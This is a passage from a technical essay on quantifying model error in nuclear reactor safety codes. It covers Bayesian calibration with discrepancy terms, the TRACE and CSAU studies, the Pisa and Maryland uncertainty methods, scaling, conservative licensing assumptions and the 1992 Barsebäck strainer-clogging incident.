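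His second example is closer to a reactor accident. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools, and the analysts want its maximum temperature. The model is θ₁t·exp(−θ₂t), where t is time, but the real temperature follows 10t/(1 + t²/10)^1.5, which peaks at 12.17 when t is 2.24. From 91 measurements between t = 0.1 and t = 1, the fit without a discrepancy term predicts a peak of 19.42 with a standard deviation of 1.55. Measurements between t = 0.4 and t = 4, a range that includes the peak, give 11.85 with a standard deviation of 0.08. An upper 95% limit based on this fit would be about 11.98, below the real peak. The same fit gives 12.77 for the initial heating rate θ₁, whose true value is 10. The early measurements give a much better heating rate (10.57) but a much worse peak, so a parameter near its physical value doesn't guarantee a good prediction.

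### Three fits of the same machine

When Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan added a zero-mean Gaussian process for δ, the posterior distribution of θ became much wider and stopped narrowing around the wrong value as data accumulated, but it still missed the true value of 0.65. Predictions at x = 1.5, inside the range of the data, were correct and improved with more measurements. O'Hagan describes the prediction at x = 6, outside the range of the data (all below x = 4), as acceptable but getting worse for larger x, and extra data did not help.

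Their last fit used knowledge of how the model fails. Friction causes no loss at zero effort, and the loss grows with effort. They therefore required δ(0) = 0, δ′(0) = 0, and a negative slope for δ at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. The fit recovered the true parameter only with realistic prior information of this kind.

A version of the problem with only two measurements shows why these results arise. Suppose analysts measure 1.182 at x = 2 and 2.167 at x = 4. Both values lie exactly on the real curve, but the analysts allow for a measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.01. For the vague discrepancy, they choose s = 0.2 and ℓ = 2. For the informed one, they assume that the loss grows with the square of effort, so δ(x) = −cx² with c unknown. This assumption is more restrictive than the one Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan made. The table gives 95% intervals.

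| | Real value | No discrepancy | Vague discrepancy | Informed discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.65 | 0.552 ± 0.004 | 0.545 ± 0.097 | 0.640 ± 0.020 |
| Output at x = 3 | 1.70 | 1.65 ± 0.01 | 1.68 ± 0.14 | 1.70 ± 0.02 |
| Output at x = 6 | 3.00 | 3.31 ± 0.03 | 3.25 ± 0.57 | 2.95 ± 0.08 |
| Output at x = 20 | 6.50 | 11.03 ± 0.09 | 10.9 ± 2.0 | 3.0 ± 1.8 |

Without δ, every interval is narrow and misses the true value. The vague discrepancy corrects the interpolation at x = 3, and at x = 6 its interval is wide enough to include the real output. Its interval for θ, however, ends at 0.642, just below the true value of 0.65. With s = 0.3 it would have reached 0.69, so whether the interval covers the true value depends on the s the analysts chose beforehand.

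The informed prior is nearly right up to x = 6, and the fit there is accurate and precise. At x = 20, the fit's error is about twice the half-width of its interval because the real loss does not keep growing with the square of effort. Two measurements between 2 and 4 could hardly have revealed this. Good performance just beyond the data is therefore weak evidence that a model will predict well much further out.

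### Why the data cannot divide the error

Adding δ creates a problem called confounding. For any value of θ, the discrepancy δ(x) = ζ(x) − θx makes the model match reality perfectly. The next table shows the discrepancy needed for each of two values of θ.

| x | Real output | δ if θ = 0.65 | δ if θ = 0.565 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.619 | −0.031 | +0.054 |
| 2 | 1.182 | −0.118 | +0.052 |
| 3 | 1.696 | −0.254 | +0.001 |
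| 4 | 2.167 | −0.433 | −0.093 |

Both columns reproduce every output exactly. Unlimited measurements would reveal the real curve between 0 and 4, but they would not favour either column. θ is therefore unidentifiable, and the choice between the columns depends entirely on the prior. A zero-mean Gaussian process gives more probability to small discrepancies that cross zero than to large ones that grow steadily. It therefore favours 0.565, the best-fitting slope, which explains why the vague fit stays close to the answer analysts get by ignoring discrepancy.

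How much this matters depends on what the parameter means. A physical parameter, such as the acceleration due to gravity, has a true value outside the model, whereas a tuning parameter has only the value that makes the model fit best. A multiplier on a closure law is closer to a tuning parameter, since no such factor exists in nature, and a reactor analyst might not care whether the fit has found its "true" value.

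Confounding also affects extrapolation, which the analyst does care about. Far from the data, a zero-mean Gaussian process returns to zero and the prediction becomes M(x, θ) alone. At x = 6, this prediction is 3.39 with the best-fitting slope and 3.90 with the true slope, while the machine delivers 3.00. Recovering the true slope makes the prediction worse unless the analyst also knows how δ continues beyond the measurements. For this reason, O'Hagan says that extrapolation requires more prior knowledge than calibration, and calls this requirement "seriously challenging".

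### Ways to separate parameter and discrepancy

Some statisticians remove the ambiguity by defining which parameter value is right. Tuo and Wu (2015) define it as the value that minimises the average squared difference between code and reality over the range of interest. Plumlee (2017) requires the discrepancy to be uncorrelated, over that range, with the change in output produced by changing the parameter. In the simple machine, both conditions give a unique value of 0.565 if the range is 0 to 4, but this value fails at x = 6. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, similarly object that Tuo and Wu's definition is ideal for tuning parameters but usually gives the wrong value for physical ones.

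Their own proposal splits the discrepancy in two:

δ(x, θ) = a(x) + b(x)(θ − θ*)

The function a(x) is the error that remains at the true parameter θ*, and the second term is the extra error from using a wrong parameter value. With one parameter, the split is unique once the analysts fix the average of a(x) over some range, by default at zero. If they left that average unknown, the split would be ambiguous again.

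In one test, Li and Xiong added a sine wave to a straight line of slope 3. From 31 measurements with low noise, their method estimated the slope at 2.997 on average, whereas a least-squares line through the origin would tend to about 2.52. The method assumes by default that the discrepancy averages zero over the range, which was correct in this test because the sine wave averages exactly zero. The discrepancy caused by friction in the simple machine does not, and the default would give a slope of about 0.575 for efforts between 0 and 4. The method also lets analysts impose a zero average only where they believe the code is accurate. Imposing it only on efforts below 0.5 would give 0.639, but an analyst would choose that range only if they already knew that friction matters least at low effort.

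Modular fitting estimates the parameter and the discrepancy in separate steps. Dakota, a software toolkit from Sandia National Laboratories, calibrates the parameters first and then calculates the discrepancy from the remaining mismatch. This is easy to do and stops a flexible δ from distorting the parameters. In the simple machine, though, the first step would estimate the parameter at about 0.565, and the discrepancy would then correct the output only where there are data. Reversing the order has a different weakness, which appears in the TRACE study below.

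Analysts can also put the discrepancy inside the model's equations. A term added to a measured output corrects only that output, so a discrepancy fitted to steam content does not correct cladding temperature. *Model discrepancy example* (Jaiswal, 2025) sets up the problem of estimating gravity from noisy measurements of a ball dropped from a tower, using a model without air resistance. An output discrepancy would be a function of time since release. If analysts instead write the acceleration as g − d(v), where v is the speed and d an unknown drag function, they can also use d for a ball thrown downwards, as long as its speed stays within the observed range.

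Confounding remains, because d can absorb a constant error in g unless the analysts fix d(0) = 0. They also have to infer the system's state at each moment, which they seldom observe completely. In a reactor code with many equations and cells, they must decide which equation to correct.

### TRACE and the share of steam in a fuel bundle

Two studies applied these ideas to the TRACE code, using measurements of void fraction, the share of steam in the coolant. Both varied multipliers on the same four closure laws: heat transfer from wall to liquid, heat transfer in subcooled boiling (boiling while the bulk of the water is below its boiling point), wall drag, and drag between steam and water. The modular study used data from the PSBT experiment and the hierarchical study used data from BFBT, so comparing their results does not show which method is better.

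*Application of the Modular Bayesian Approach for Inverse Uncertainty Quantification* used 74 steady-state PSBT tests on one type of heated bundle. TRACE tended to predict too little steam at the highest measuring point, which suggested a discrepancy. Chen Wang trained one Gaussian process on the code's output and another on the discrepancy. He reserved 20 tests for calibrating the multipliers and used the other 54 for the discrepancy, choosing the 20 so that their conditions lay inside the range of the 54. The two sets had to differ because a Gaussian process can fit the discrepancy exactly on its own training data, leaving no remaining error to use for calibrating the multipliers.

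Wang calculated the discrepancy with every multiplier at its standard value of 1, and this choice largely determines the calibration result. If the second Gaussian process captured the mismatch perfectly, subtracting it from a measurement would leave only noise and the code's output at the standard multipliers, so the best multipliers would be 1. The procedure protects the parameters from overfitting by assuming that the standard values are about right. That may be reasonable for a code whose developers tuned it on many experiments, but the PSBT data do not test the assumption.

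Wang, Wu and Kozlowski (2023), in *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification by Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling*, used a different approach for 86 BFBT tests, each with void measurements at four heights. They saw no obvious discrepancy in TRACE's predictions and left δ out. Instead, they let every multiplier vary from test to test and assumed that each multiplier's 86 values came from a common normal distribution, whose mean and standard deviation they estimated.

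| Multiplier | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Heat transfer, wall to liquid | 1.63 | 0.66 |
| Heat transfer, subcooled boiling | 1.32 | 0.18 |
| Drag at the wall | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| Drag between steam and water | 1.26 | 0.15 |

They compared this with the usual single-level fit, in which all tests share one value. When they split the data randomly in half, the single-level fit gave clearly different distributions for the two halves. The hierarchical distributions changed much less, because an unusual test can have its own multiplier without shifting the common mean very far. This stability is an advantage over the fits in PREMIUM, where seemingly small choices changed the ranges so much.

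The gain in accuracy was small. The next table gives the mean absolute error in void fraction, in per cent.

| Measuring point | Standard multipliers | Calibrated multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 1.84 | 1.71 |
| 4 (highest) | 1.51 | 1.31 |

The average error over the four points falls only from 1.43 to 1.40, and the error at the second point increases. These errors are also for the same tests that Wang and colleagues used for the fit. BFBT includes five types of assembly and they used one, so predicting the other four would have been a natural next check.

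The spread of the first multiplier deserves some suspicion. A standard deviation of 0.66 may mean that the data say little about this multiplier, or that its best value changes from test to test. In the second case the closure law has the wrong form, as may have happened in PREMIUM. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the right multipliers may vary with the conditions. They decline to fit separate values for each regime, because BEPU users want simple input distributions. The hierarchical model therefore turns a possibly systematic error into random scatter, and an analyst can't use it to work out which way the code will err at a given pressure. (The normal distribution also gives about 0.7% of draws a negative heat-transfer multiplier, which has no physical meaning.)

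Wang and colleagues leave combining the two methods to future work. The combined method would let multipliers vary between tests while a separate δ represents errors that vary systematically with the conditions. It would need more data than either method alone, and confounding would be harder to control because a systematic error could be attributed to the common mean, the individual multipliers or δ.

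### Carrying a discrepancy to untested conditions

Recent methods for extrapolation mostly add structure to δ so that it no longer just returns to zero. Jaiswal's falling-ball example, from the course material of Nuclear TALENT, a training programme for nuclear physicists, is a simple case. According to *The ball-drop model*, a standard Gaussian process predicts well at times for which there are data, but a reliable estimate of gravity needs a better-informed one. The course uses a nonstationary process, whose variability can change with time. Air resistance is close to zero at release and grows as the ball speeds up, so analysts can make δ nearly zero at the start and let it grow. This uses the same kind of knowledge as the constraints on the simple machine, and it requires knowing that the missing effect is drag.

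Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, extend the two-part discrepancy of 2022 (this is a different Li from the 2022 paper, with the same co-author). The earlier version treats the error from a wrong parameter as proportional to θ − θ*, which is accurate only when the difference is small or the code responds linearly to the parameter. They add a remainder proportional to (θ − θ*)² and require it to average zero over chosen ranges, which keeps the parameter identifiable. They also make the whole model Bayesian, so it gives intervals as well as estimates.

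The paper applies its method to the mirrors that direct extreme ultraviolet light in chip-making machines. These mirrors consist of many thin layers, and engineers need to know how they behave when hot. The paper reports that its predictions were accurate at temperatures far above those in the training data, and much better than those from existing calibration methods.

The result probably depends on which part of the error dominates in the new conditions. Better estimates of θ* help when the code's physics remains sound at high temperature and the wrong parameter value caused most of the error. They do not determine a(x), the error that remains at the true parameter, outside the tested range. In the simple machine, a perfect value of θ would not help at x = 6, because all of the error there comes from a(x). The method still needs the average of a(x) as an input, which defaults to zero. Li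 and Xiong write that the discrepancy "can only be approximated" because the calibration problem is inherently unidentifiable.

This suggests that before trusting an extrapolation for a reactor, analysts could fit the discrepancy to the milder tests in their database, predict the more severe ones, and see whether the intervals widen enough to cover the measured results. Failing this check would be strong evidence against the method, but passing it would support extrapolation only over a similar distance and within the same physics, as the informed fit at x = 6 and x = 20 illustrates.

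### A phenomenon absent from every experiment

A second machine could behave exactly like the first up to x = 8, where its drive belt begins to slip. Measurements between 0 and 4 have the same distribution for both machines, so the same prior and readings give the same θ, δ and prediction at x = 10. That prediction may be good for one machine and far too high for the other. More measurements below 4 would not help, nor would a better emulator or a better way to separate θ from δ.

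Analysts can widen the prior on δ for conditions beyond the data. But an interval wide enough for the slipping belt is equally wide for the sound machine, and analysts have to choose the width without having seen a belt slip. Some statisticians distinguish internal discrepancy, which they can assess by experimenting on the code, from external discrepancy, which includes undiscovered science and cannot be quantified by running the code. mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, the documentation of an emulation package, says that a discrepancy has no true value and is best seen as a tool for representing the gap between model and reality.

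In reactor safety, the discrepancy term can correct a heat-transfer law that is inaccurate at high pressure if the tests include high pressure. But if no test in the database had debris in the water, the term can't account for debris clogging the strainers of the emergency cooling pumps, a problem that engineers recognised only after an incident.

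## Biases from tests and retained conservatism in reactor accident methods

Multipliers and discrepancy functions both depend on a statistical fit, but engineers can also work out a known error's effect in degrees and add it to the calculated temperature. The best-known method of this kind is CSAU (Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty), which a group of specialists developed for the NRC in the 1980s so that realistic codes could be used in licensing. According to *Realistic Large Break LOCA Methodology* (Carlson, 2003), the group's members came from the NRC, national laboratories and universities, with none from industry.

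In *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins Part 1*, Boyack, Duffey and colleagues (1988) demonstrated the method on a Westinghouse reactor with four cooling loops. They used TRAC, a predecessor of the TRACE code, to simulate a large break in a cold leg, one of the pipes that return cooled water to the reactor vessel. Sampling the parameters gave a peak cladding temperature of 786 °C at the 95% level. Adding five biases raised this to 856 °C and moved the peak to a later stage of the accident. The full study appeared as the NRC's *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (1989).

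### Ranking the phenomena and checking the code

CSAU has 14 steps. Analysts first specify the accident and the plant, because a code can be accurate for one accident and poor for another. Experts then list and rank the phenomena that could affect the result. In the demonstration, they went through the plant component by component and found more than 40 phenomena. Quantifying the uncertainty of every one would have taken too many resources, so they kept only those with a large effect on the peak temperature.

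The ranking relied partly on the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare items two at a time. If they judge A three times as important as B, and B twice as important as C, the weights are 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. Real judgements are rarely so consistent, so the procedure calculates the weights that fit them best. The weights add up to 1 even if the list omits an important phenomenon, so they cannot be used to detect the omission.

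Six phenomena ranked highly:

- the flow of steam and water out of the break
- the heat stored in the fuel and how fast it escapes
- the behaviour of the coolant pumps when steam and water pass through them together
- steam binding, in which droplets carried out of the core boil in the steam generators and the extra steam pushes back against the water entering the core
- emergency water bypass, in which steam sweeps the emergency water out through the break before it can reach the bottom of the vessel
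- gas that does not condense, such as the nitrogen that pressurises the emergency water tanks

The group froze one version of TRAC so that later changes to the program could not undermine the conclusions. They then compared its documentation with the ranked list. TRAC could follow nitrogen as a gas but had no model for nitrogen dissolved in the water. The group found this gap because the experts had put nitrogen on the list.

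In the next steps, analysts measure the code's accuracy and the effect of scale. They compare its predictions with results from separate-effects tests, which isolate one phenomenon and sometimes run at full size, and from scaled-down integral tests of the whole cooling system. They divide the plant and the test facilities into cells in the same way. Boyack and colleagues used the integral tests only as supporting evidence because they held that a code's accuracy in a small facility does not transfer directly to a full-size plant.

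In the last steps, the group combined the uncertainties. For the first temperature peak, it varied seven parameters, including fuel conductivity and the flow rate through the break. It gave the parameters uniform distributions because the literature supported no particular shape. TRAC calculated 184 peak temperatures, each with one to four parameters changed. The group fitted a response surface (a simple formula that approximates the code) to these results and sampled it 50,000 times.

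### The five biases

The cladding temperature had one peak during blowdown, when the system empties through the break, and two during reflood. The table gives the results for each peak in °C. The biases are the kelvin values that Boyack and colleagues report, and the totals may differ by a degree because of rounding.

| | Blowdown | First reflood peak | Second reflood peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, sampled parameters only | 628 | 526 | 403 |
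| 95% value, sampled parameters only | 786 | 759 | 724 |
| Hottest coolant channel | +35 | +14 | −8 |
| Dissolved nitrogen | none | +10 | +10 |
| Faulty heat-transfer formula | +26 | +47 | +89 |
| Steam binding | none | −5 | +59 |
| Emergency water bypass | none | −19 | −19 |
| All biases | +61 | +47 | +131 |
| 95% value with biases | 847 | 806 | 856 |

The five biases have different causes. TRAC could have modelled the hottest coolant channel, but the group left it out to save money. TRAC could not model dissolved nitrogen. The heat-transfer bias corrects for a coding error that made the temperature too low when the program applied a published formula. The last two cover processes that TRAC modelled badly: the lifting of droplets out of the core, which leads to steam binding, and the effect of vessel size on bypass.

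The second reflood peak is the lowest of the three peaks before the biases are applied and the highest afterward. Analysts who had only sampled parameters would have reported a temperature 70 °C too low by this reckoning and concentrated on the wrong part of the accident. Boyack and colleagues point out that the two largest corrections came from defects that programmers could fix.

Sampled parameters still account for most of the difference between the mean and the final 95% value, about 320 of the 450 °C at the second reflood peak. But the demonstration shows that model errors can be large enough to change the answer even when the parameters have wide ranges.

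### How the bypass and nitrogen corrections were calculated

Rohatgi, Neymotin and colleagues, in *Bias in Peak Clad Temperature Predictions Due to Uncertainties in Modeling*, explain where two of the corrections came from. The core has almost no cooling while emergency water refills the bottom of the vessel, so the cladding temperature rises steadily until the water reaches it. An error in the predicted refill time therefore becomes an error in temperature:

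ΔT = r(Δt₁ + Δt₂ + Δt₃ + Δt₄)

Here r is the average rate at which the cladding heats up, and the four Δt terms are errors in the lengths of successive periods of the refill. In the first period all the emergency water escapes, in the second it accumulates before falling, in the third it falls against rising steam, and in the fourth it falls freely.

For bypass, Rohatgi and colleagues used data from the Upper Plenum Test Facility (UPTF) in Germany, which reproduced the relevant parts of a reactor vessel at full size. They estimated a bias of −19 °C, of which −17.7 °C came from the second period. A negative bias means that TRAC predicted too high a temperature. The estimate depends heavily on the steam flow above which no water gets down, and they describe the data for that quantity as sparse.

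A separate model of nitrogen coming out of solution was used to estimate how much the gas would lengthen the refill. This gave a bias of +9.9 °C, based partly on worst-case calculations. A side calculation like this can cover a process for which the code has no equation.

Adding a fixed number of degrees is still an approximation, because the rate r comes from one reference calculation and the cladding heats up faster in the hot runs that determine the 95% value. If r were 25% higher in those runs, the same delay from nitrogen would add 12 °C instead of 10. The difference is small here but would matter more for a bias of 100 °C. Analysts could avoid it by adding the delay in seconds to each run before taking the 95% value.

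### Attaching test errors to the plant calculation

The University of Pisa's method starts with the errors in the code's outputs. *Error Sources Considered in the "UMAE Driven" CIAU Methodology* (Kovtonyuk, Petruzzi and D'Auria, 2011) describes its two parts. UMAE (Uncertainty Method based on Accuracy Extrapolation) compares code calculations with measurements from integral tests. CIAU (Code with capability of Internal Assessment of Uncertainty) stores the errors and applies them automatically when the code calculates a plant accident.

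CIAU sorts the errors by plant condition, which it describes by six quantities, including pressure, coolant mass, core power and cladding temperature. It divides each quantity into intervals, and each combination of intervals is one condition. For each condition, it stores how far the code's values typically were from the measurements and how early or late the calculated events were. When the plant calculation reaches a condition, CIAU uses the errors stored for it to draw a band around the result.

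Suppose that in tests passing through a certain condition, the code's predicted cladding temperature was typically wrong by 40 °C and its predicted events were early or late by 10 seconds. If the plant calculation reaches that condition with the temperature rising at 3 °C per second, the timing error corresponds to a further 30 °C error. The uncertainty band has to allow for both errors, and it can vary during the accident as the plant's condition changes.

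This approach avoids the need to choose which inputs to sample. Kovtonyuk and colleagues estimate that a typical plant model has up to about 100,000 input values, of which analysts usually vary several tens. An output error reflects all of these inputs, along with closure laws and cell sizes. In *The CASUALIDAD Method for Uncertainty Evaluations of Best-Estimate Code Calculations*, Petruzzi (2016) says that natural circulation, the flow driven by density differences after the pumps stop, depends on how the model is divided into cells as well as on its equations.

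Output errors can even include the effect of a phenomenon nobody has listed, provided it occurred in the test. But the analyst does not learn what caused the error, and so cannot tell whether the cause will be stronger or weaker in the plant.

The method also needs a great deal of data. Six quantities with only five intervals each would give 15,625 possible conditions, and experiments pass through only some of them. Errors enter the database only if they meet a set of acceptability conditions. This filter sensibly prevents extrapolation from calculations that failed to reproduce the test, but it also means the stored errors describe the code when it works reasonably well. A regulator would want to know how many calculations failed and why.

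### Updating the output with test data

IMTHUA (Integrated Methodology for Thermal-Hydraulics Uncertainty Analysis) combines the two approaches. Pourgol-Mohammad, Mosleh and Modarres developed it at the University of Maryland for the NRC and described it in *Integrated Methodology for Thermal-Hydraulics Code Uncertainty Analysis* (2007). As mentioned earlier, it can switch between alternative models or mix them during a run.

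In the first phase, experts rank phenomena by both importance and uncertainty, so that effort does not go into important processes that are already well understood. Analysts then examine the code's sub-models for each relevant phenomenon. They can apply a correction factor or a bias if there is only one sub-model, or sample among them if there are several. They run the code many times to obtain a distribution for the output.

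In the second phase, Pourgol-Mohammad and colleagues use Bayes' rule to revise that distribution with measurements from integral tests. They give less weight to data that are only partly relevant to the plant. They intend this step to cover sources of uncertainty that the first phase missed or screened out. UMAE-CIAU can also cover such sources, but IMTHUA retains information about which sub-models and inputs caused the calculated spread.

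The effect of such an update depends greatly on what the analysts choose to revise. In a simplified example, sampling gives a temperature of 850 °C with a standard deviation of 60 °C. Comparable tests suggest that the code predicts temperatures 80 °C too low, with a standard deviation of 40 °C. The table shows 95% values in °C with the tests at full weight and at a quarter weight, which doubles the standard deviation of the bias to 80 °C.

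| Treatment | Tests count fully | Tests count a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled parameters only | 949 | 949 |
| Revise the temperature directly | 960 | 958 |
| Add 80 °C, as in CSAU | 1,029 | 1,029 |
| Estimate the code's error, then add it | 1,049 | 1,094 |

Revising the temperature directly raises the limit by only 11 °C, although the tests found an error of 80 °C. The update treats the sampled band as independent evidence that the real temperature is near 850 °C, but the band came from the code that the tests contradicted. It also gives a slightly lower limit when the tests are less relevant, when it should give a higher one. The last row treats the error as the unknown quantity, with no prior assumption about its size, and the limit rises as the tests become less informative. The CSAU figure falls between the two because it corrects for the error but leaves out the uncertainty of the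 correction. Using a worst-case bias instead of an average one can compensate for this omission.

Pourgol-Mohammad and colleagues demonstrated IMTHUA on the Marviken critical-flow tests and on a large-break test in LOFT, an experimental facility with a small nuclear reactor. They list a full-scale power plant as future work, so the demonstrations do not establish that the updated band would hold for such a plant.

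### Whether errors carry over to a full-size plant

UMAE treats the code's accuracy as a statistical quantity that does not depend on scale, so it applies the errors found in small facilities to the plant. IMTHUA relies on a weaker version of this assumption because its weights can reduce the influence of a dissimilar test, but someone has to choose those weights. CSAU relies on the assumption wherever full-scale data are missing. Rohatgi and colleagues call their use of full-scale tests a major exception among the bias estimates in the CSAU demonstration.

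The evidence for the assumption comes from running the same codes on tests of different sizes. Bestion, D'Auria and colleagues (2016), in *The OECD/NEA/CSNI SOAR on Scaling*, conclude that the accuracy of the predictions "may not depend upon the scale" of the experiments. (D'Auria also co-wrote the 2011 account of UMAE-CIAU.) They describe small-break tests with similar overall results in five facilities, all roughly as tall as a reactor, with volumes from 1/712 to 1/48 of the plant's. If size strongly affected this accident, one would expect the largest facility to behave differently from the smallest.

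That is good evidence for small breaks, but extrapolating from the facilities to the plant is still a large step. The largest of the five facilities had about 15 times the volume of the smallest, and the plant has 48 times the volume of the largest. The facilities also share some distortions, so they can agree with each other and all differ from a reactor in the same way. Keeping the full height while reducing the volume produces tall, thin vessels with too much metal surface for the water they contain, and side-to-side flow is hard to reproduce in them.

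Bypass is a direct counterexample because the error changed sign with scale. Boyack and colleagues report that TRAC predicted too much water reaching the bottom of the vessel in models at one-fifteenth to one-fifth scale, and too little at full scale. A correction based on the small tests would have raised the calculated temperature, when the full-scale tests showed that it should be lowered. This mistake would have been on the safe side, but nobody could have known that without the full-scale tests, and another such mistake could make the calculated temperature too low. PREMIUM's quench-front errors also changed sign between a smaller and a larger facility, although the facilities differed in several ways besides size.

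Defenders of the Pisa method can reply that it sets conditions on extrapolation. Analysts must divide the plant into cells by the same criteria as the test facility and show that the calculated plant behaviour is consistent with measurements from a qualified test. Bestion and colleagues also describe a check in which analysts run the plant model under the conditions of a test, scaled up by volume, to see whether the same phenomena appear.

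These checks can catch a badly built plant model, but they cannot establish whether the code scales correctly, because the code itself calculates the plant behaviour used in the comparison. If the code omits an effect that grows with size, the calculated plant will resemble the small test and pass. Only measurements at a larger scale can test the scaling independently. Engineers can build full-size equipment to study one phenomenon, such as bypass, which is why UPTF was worth its cost, but they cannot do the same for a complete accident in a power plant.

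Justifying the assumption separately for each phenomenon is therefore more reasonable than accepting or rejecting it for a whole code. Results at several scales may support extrapolation for the slow, mostly vertical flows of a small break. For three-dimensional flow in a large break, the bias should follow any trend across scales, and even then the step to full scale needs full-scale data or a generous allowance.

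### Keeping a pessimistic assumption

Analysts can also leave an error uncorrected when they believe it makes the predicted result worse than reality. In the CSAU demonstration, the group could have omitted the bypass correction of −19 °C. The final temperature would then have been 875 °C instead of 856 °C, leaving 19 °C as an allowance for other errors. With retained conservatism, analysts don't need to assign a probability to whatever the model leaves out, and a regulator can check that the assumption is present without judging a statistical method.

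US licensing rules contain a larger example involving the same phenomenon. In the late 1960s, experimenters at the Idaho National Laboratory used a small test facility called Semiscale to simulate a large break. As Bestion and colleagues recount, almost all the emergency water injected during blowdown went out through the break and missed the core. Later work found that how much water reaches the core depends strongly on the width of the gap through which it falls, and Semiscale's gap was far narrower than a reactor's. At the time of the tests, nobody could calculate how much water would reach the core in a full-size reactor.

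Appendix K, the pessimistic licensing method that came into force in January 1974, required applicants to subtract all the emergency water injected during the bypass period from the water in the vessel, rather than calculate how much was lost. This was sensible given the Semiscale results and the lack of full-scale data. It also proved conservative, because even TRAC's realistic calculation, which let some water through, underestimated how much would get through at full scale.

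Boyack and colleagues cite a 1977 calculation of how much such conservative assumptions raised the predicted peak temperature. Removing five of them one after another, including extra decay heat (the heat that fuel produces after shutdown) and the bypass rule, lowered the reflood peak by about 390 °C in total. That is three times the largest sum of biases in the CSAU demonstration. An unmodelled process would have had to raise the actual peak by a similar amount to use up this allowance.

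However, the margin was calculated with a code rather than measured, so it included any errors in the code. The contribution of each assumption also depended on the order in which the analysts removed them. The figure applied only to reflood. The same five assumptions hardly changed the blowdown peak, so they provided almost no allowance for a process missing from the model that would have made blowdown worse.

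An assumption that is conservative for one accident may also be non-conservative for another. Assuming extra decay heat makes a calculated loss-of-coolant accident more severe because the danger is overheating. When a steam pipe breaks, the danger is that the water cools so much that the chain reaction restarts. Extra decay heat would keep the water warmer and make the calculated accident less severe. An engineer who does not know what is missing from a model cannot be sure which assumption is conservative.

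The allowance can also disappear when the analysis improves. Suppose a pessimistic method predicts 1,190 °C, just below the limit of 1,204 °C, and a realistic method gives a 95% value of 800 °C for the same plant. An unmodelled process that adds 150 °C would bring the temperature to 950 °C, still below the limit. If the owner then raises the reactor's power until the realistic method also gives 1,190 °C, the same process would bring it to 1,340 °C, above the limit. The reported margin is 14 °C both under the pessimistic method at the original power and under the realistic method at the higher power, but the plant has lost nearly all its protection against errors outside the calculation.

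Boyack and colleagues list higher power, longer fuel cycles and relaxed operating rules among the possible benefits of the realistic approach, and many US utilities applied for higher power. They did not necessarily use up the whole allowance. Regulators kept the temperature limit and pessimistic assumptions about equipment failures, and the CSAU result was still about 350 °C below the limit.

There is also a good case for refinement. A pessimistic calculation can make engineers less interested in what the code gets wrong, since the result passes anyway. CSAU's realistic calculation led the group to identify a coding error with an effect of 89 °C and a poor droplet model with an effect of 59 °C. Appendix K's assumptions were also not chosen to match the likely size of unknown effects, so there is no reason to think that 390 °C was the right amount.

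It is probably better to refine the calculation but decide separately how much of the resulting margin the owner may use. A regulator could allow credit for a corrected bias only where full-scale tests support it, and hold a fixed part of the margin in reserve for causes outside the model. Someone would then have to choose the size of that reserve, as NASA did for the numerical margins discussed in the section on the Space Shuttle. A temperature reserve would also do little if emergency water stopped reaching the core, because the cladding would keep heating until the reserve was gone.

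## Debris on emergency cooling strainers, a phenomenon missing from the calculation

On 28 July 1992, a valve opened by mistake at Barsebäck-2, a boiling-water reactor in southern Sweden. About an hour later, loose insulation was clogging the strainers that protect the emergency cooling pumps. The plant's owner had concluded in its safety analysis that the strainers would not need cleaning during the first ten hours of a loss-of-coolant accident.

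The NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-71* (1992) describes an incident at a reactor that was restarting after its annual shutdown and had reached only 1 or 2% of full power. A leaking pilot valve caused a safety valve to open and blow steam into the space around the reactor vessel, and the emergency cooling and spray systems started automatically. The steam tore about 200 kg of mineral wool off nearby equipment, and an estimated 100 kg of it washed into the pool that supplies the emergency pumps. Two of the five strainers were in use, and both became partly plugged. Operators reversed the flow to clean them and shut the reactor down without further trouble.

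A real pipe break would have clogged the strainers much sooner. The Swedish regulator SKI estimated that a large break at full power would do so in perhaps 20 minutes, according to an announcement republished by Laka, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy. SKI kept the country's five oldest boiling-water reactors shut until their owners could show that the pumps would keep working.

Engineers already knew that strainers could clog, so clogging itself was not an unknown unknown. The NRC had declared it an unresolved safety issue in 1979, and Serkiz (1985), in *Containment Emergency Sump Performance*, set out the agency's technical findings. The NRC decided that the risk did not justify changes to existing US plants. According to *The CSNI/PWG-1 international task group on ECCS reliability*, European tests in the late 1970s had already indicated that the US guidance on strainers was inadequate,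 but regulators and industry considered the matter resolved until Barsebäck. Engineers had badly misjudged how fast clogging happened. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Updated Knowledge Base for Long Term Core Cooling Reliability* (2013) records that the research after Barsebäck also found physical processes that nobody had recognised as important.

Owners of the older Swedish plants had installed equipment to reverse the flow through the strainers and monitors to measure the pressure drop across them, even though they had calculated that it would be ten hours before they might need either. That estimate was wrong by a factor of ten at Barsebäck, and the equipment compensated for the error.

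### Why the temperature calculation could not show the problem

A pump needs enough pressure at its inlet to stop the water from boiling there. If the pressure falls too low, bubbles form and collapse inside the pump. This is cavitation, which reduces the flow and can damage the pump. Engineers express the margin against it as a height of water:

m = H − h

Here H is the margin with clean strainers, and h is the head loss, the pressure lost pushing water through the debris. If H is 3 metres, the pump still works with a head loss of 1 metre but not with 4 metres.

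The codes that calculate peak cladding temperature have no equation for h. Analysts typically give the code a table of how much water the pumps deliver at each reactor pressure, and they may vary that flow by a few per cent along with the other uncertain inputs. Water therefore reaches the core in all 59 runs, so even a narrow spread in the calculated temperatures is no evidence that the supply is reliable.

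The calculation also ends too early to include strainer clogging. In a large break, the cladding reaches its peak temperature within minutes, and analysts stop the run once the core has cooled. The CSAU demonstration's limit of 856 °C would have been the same whether the strainers stayed clear for an hour or a month. Its experts ranked phenomena by their effect on peak temperature, so they had no reason to list a process that acts later.

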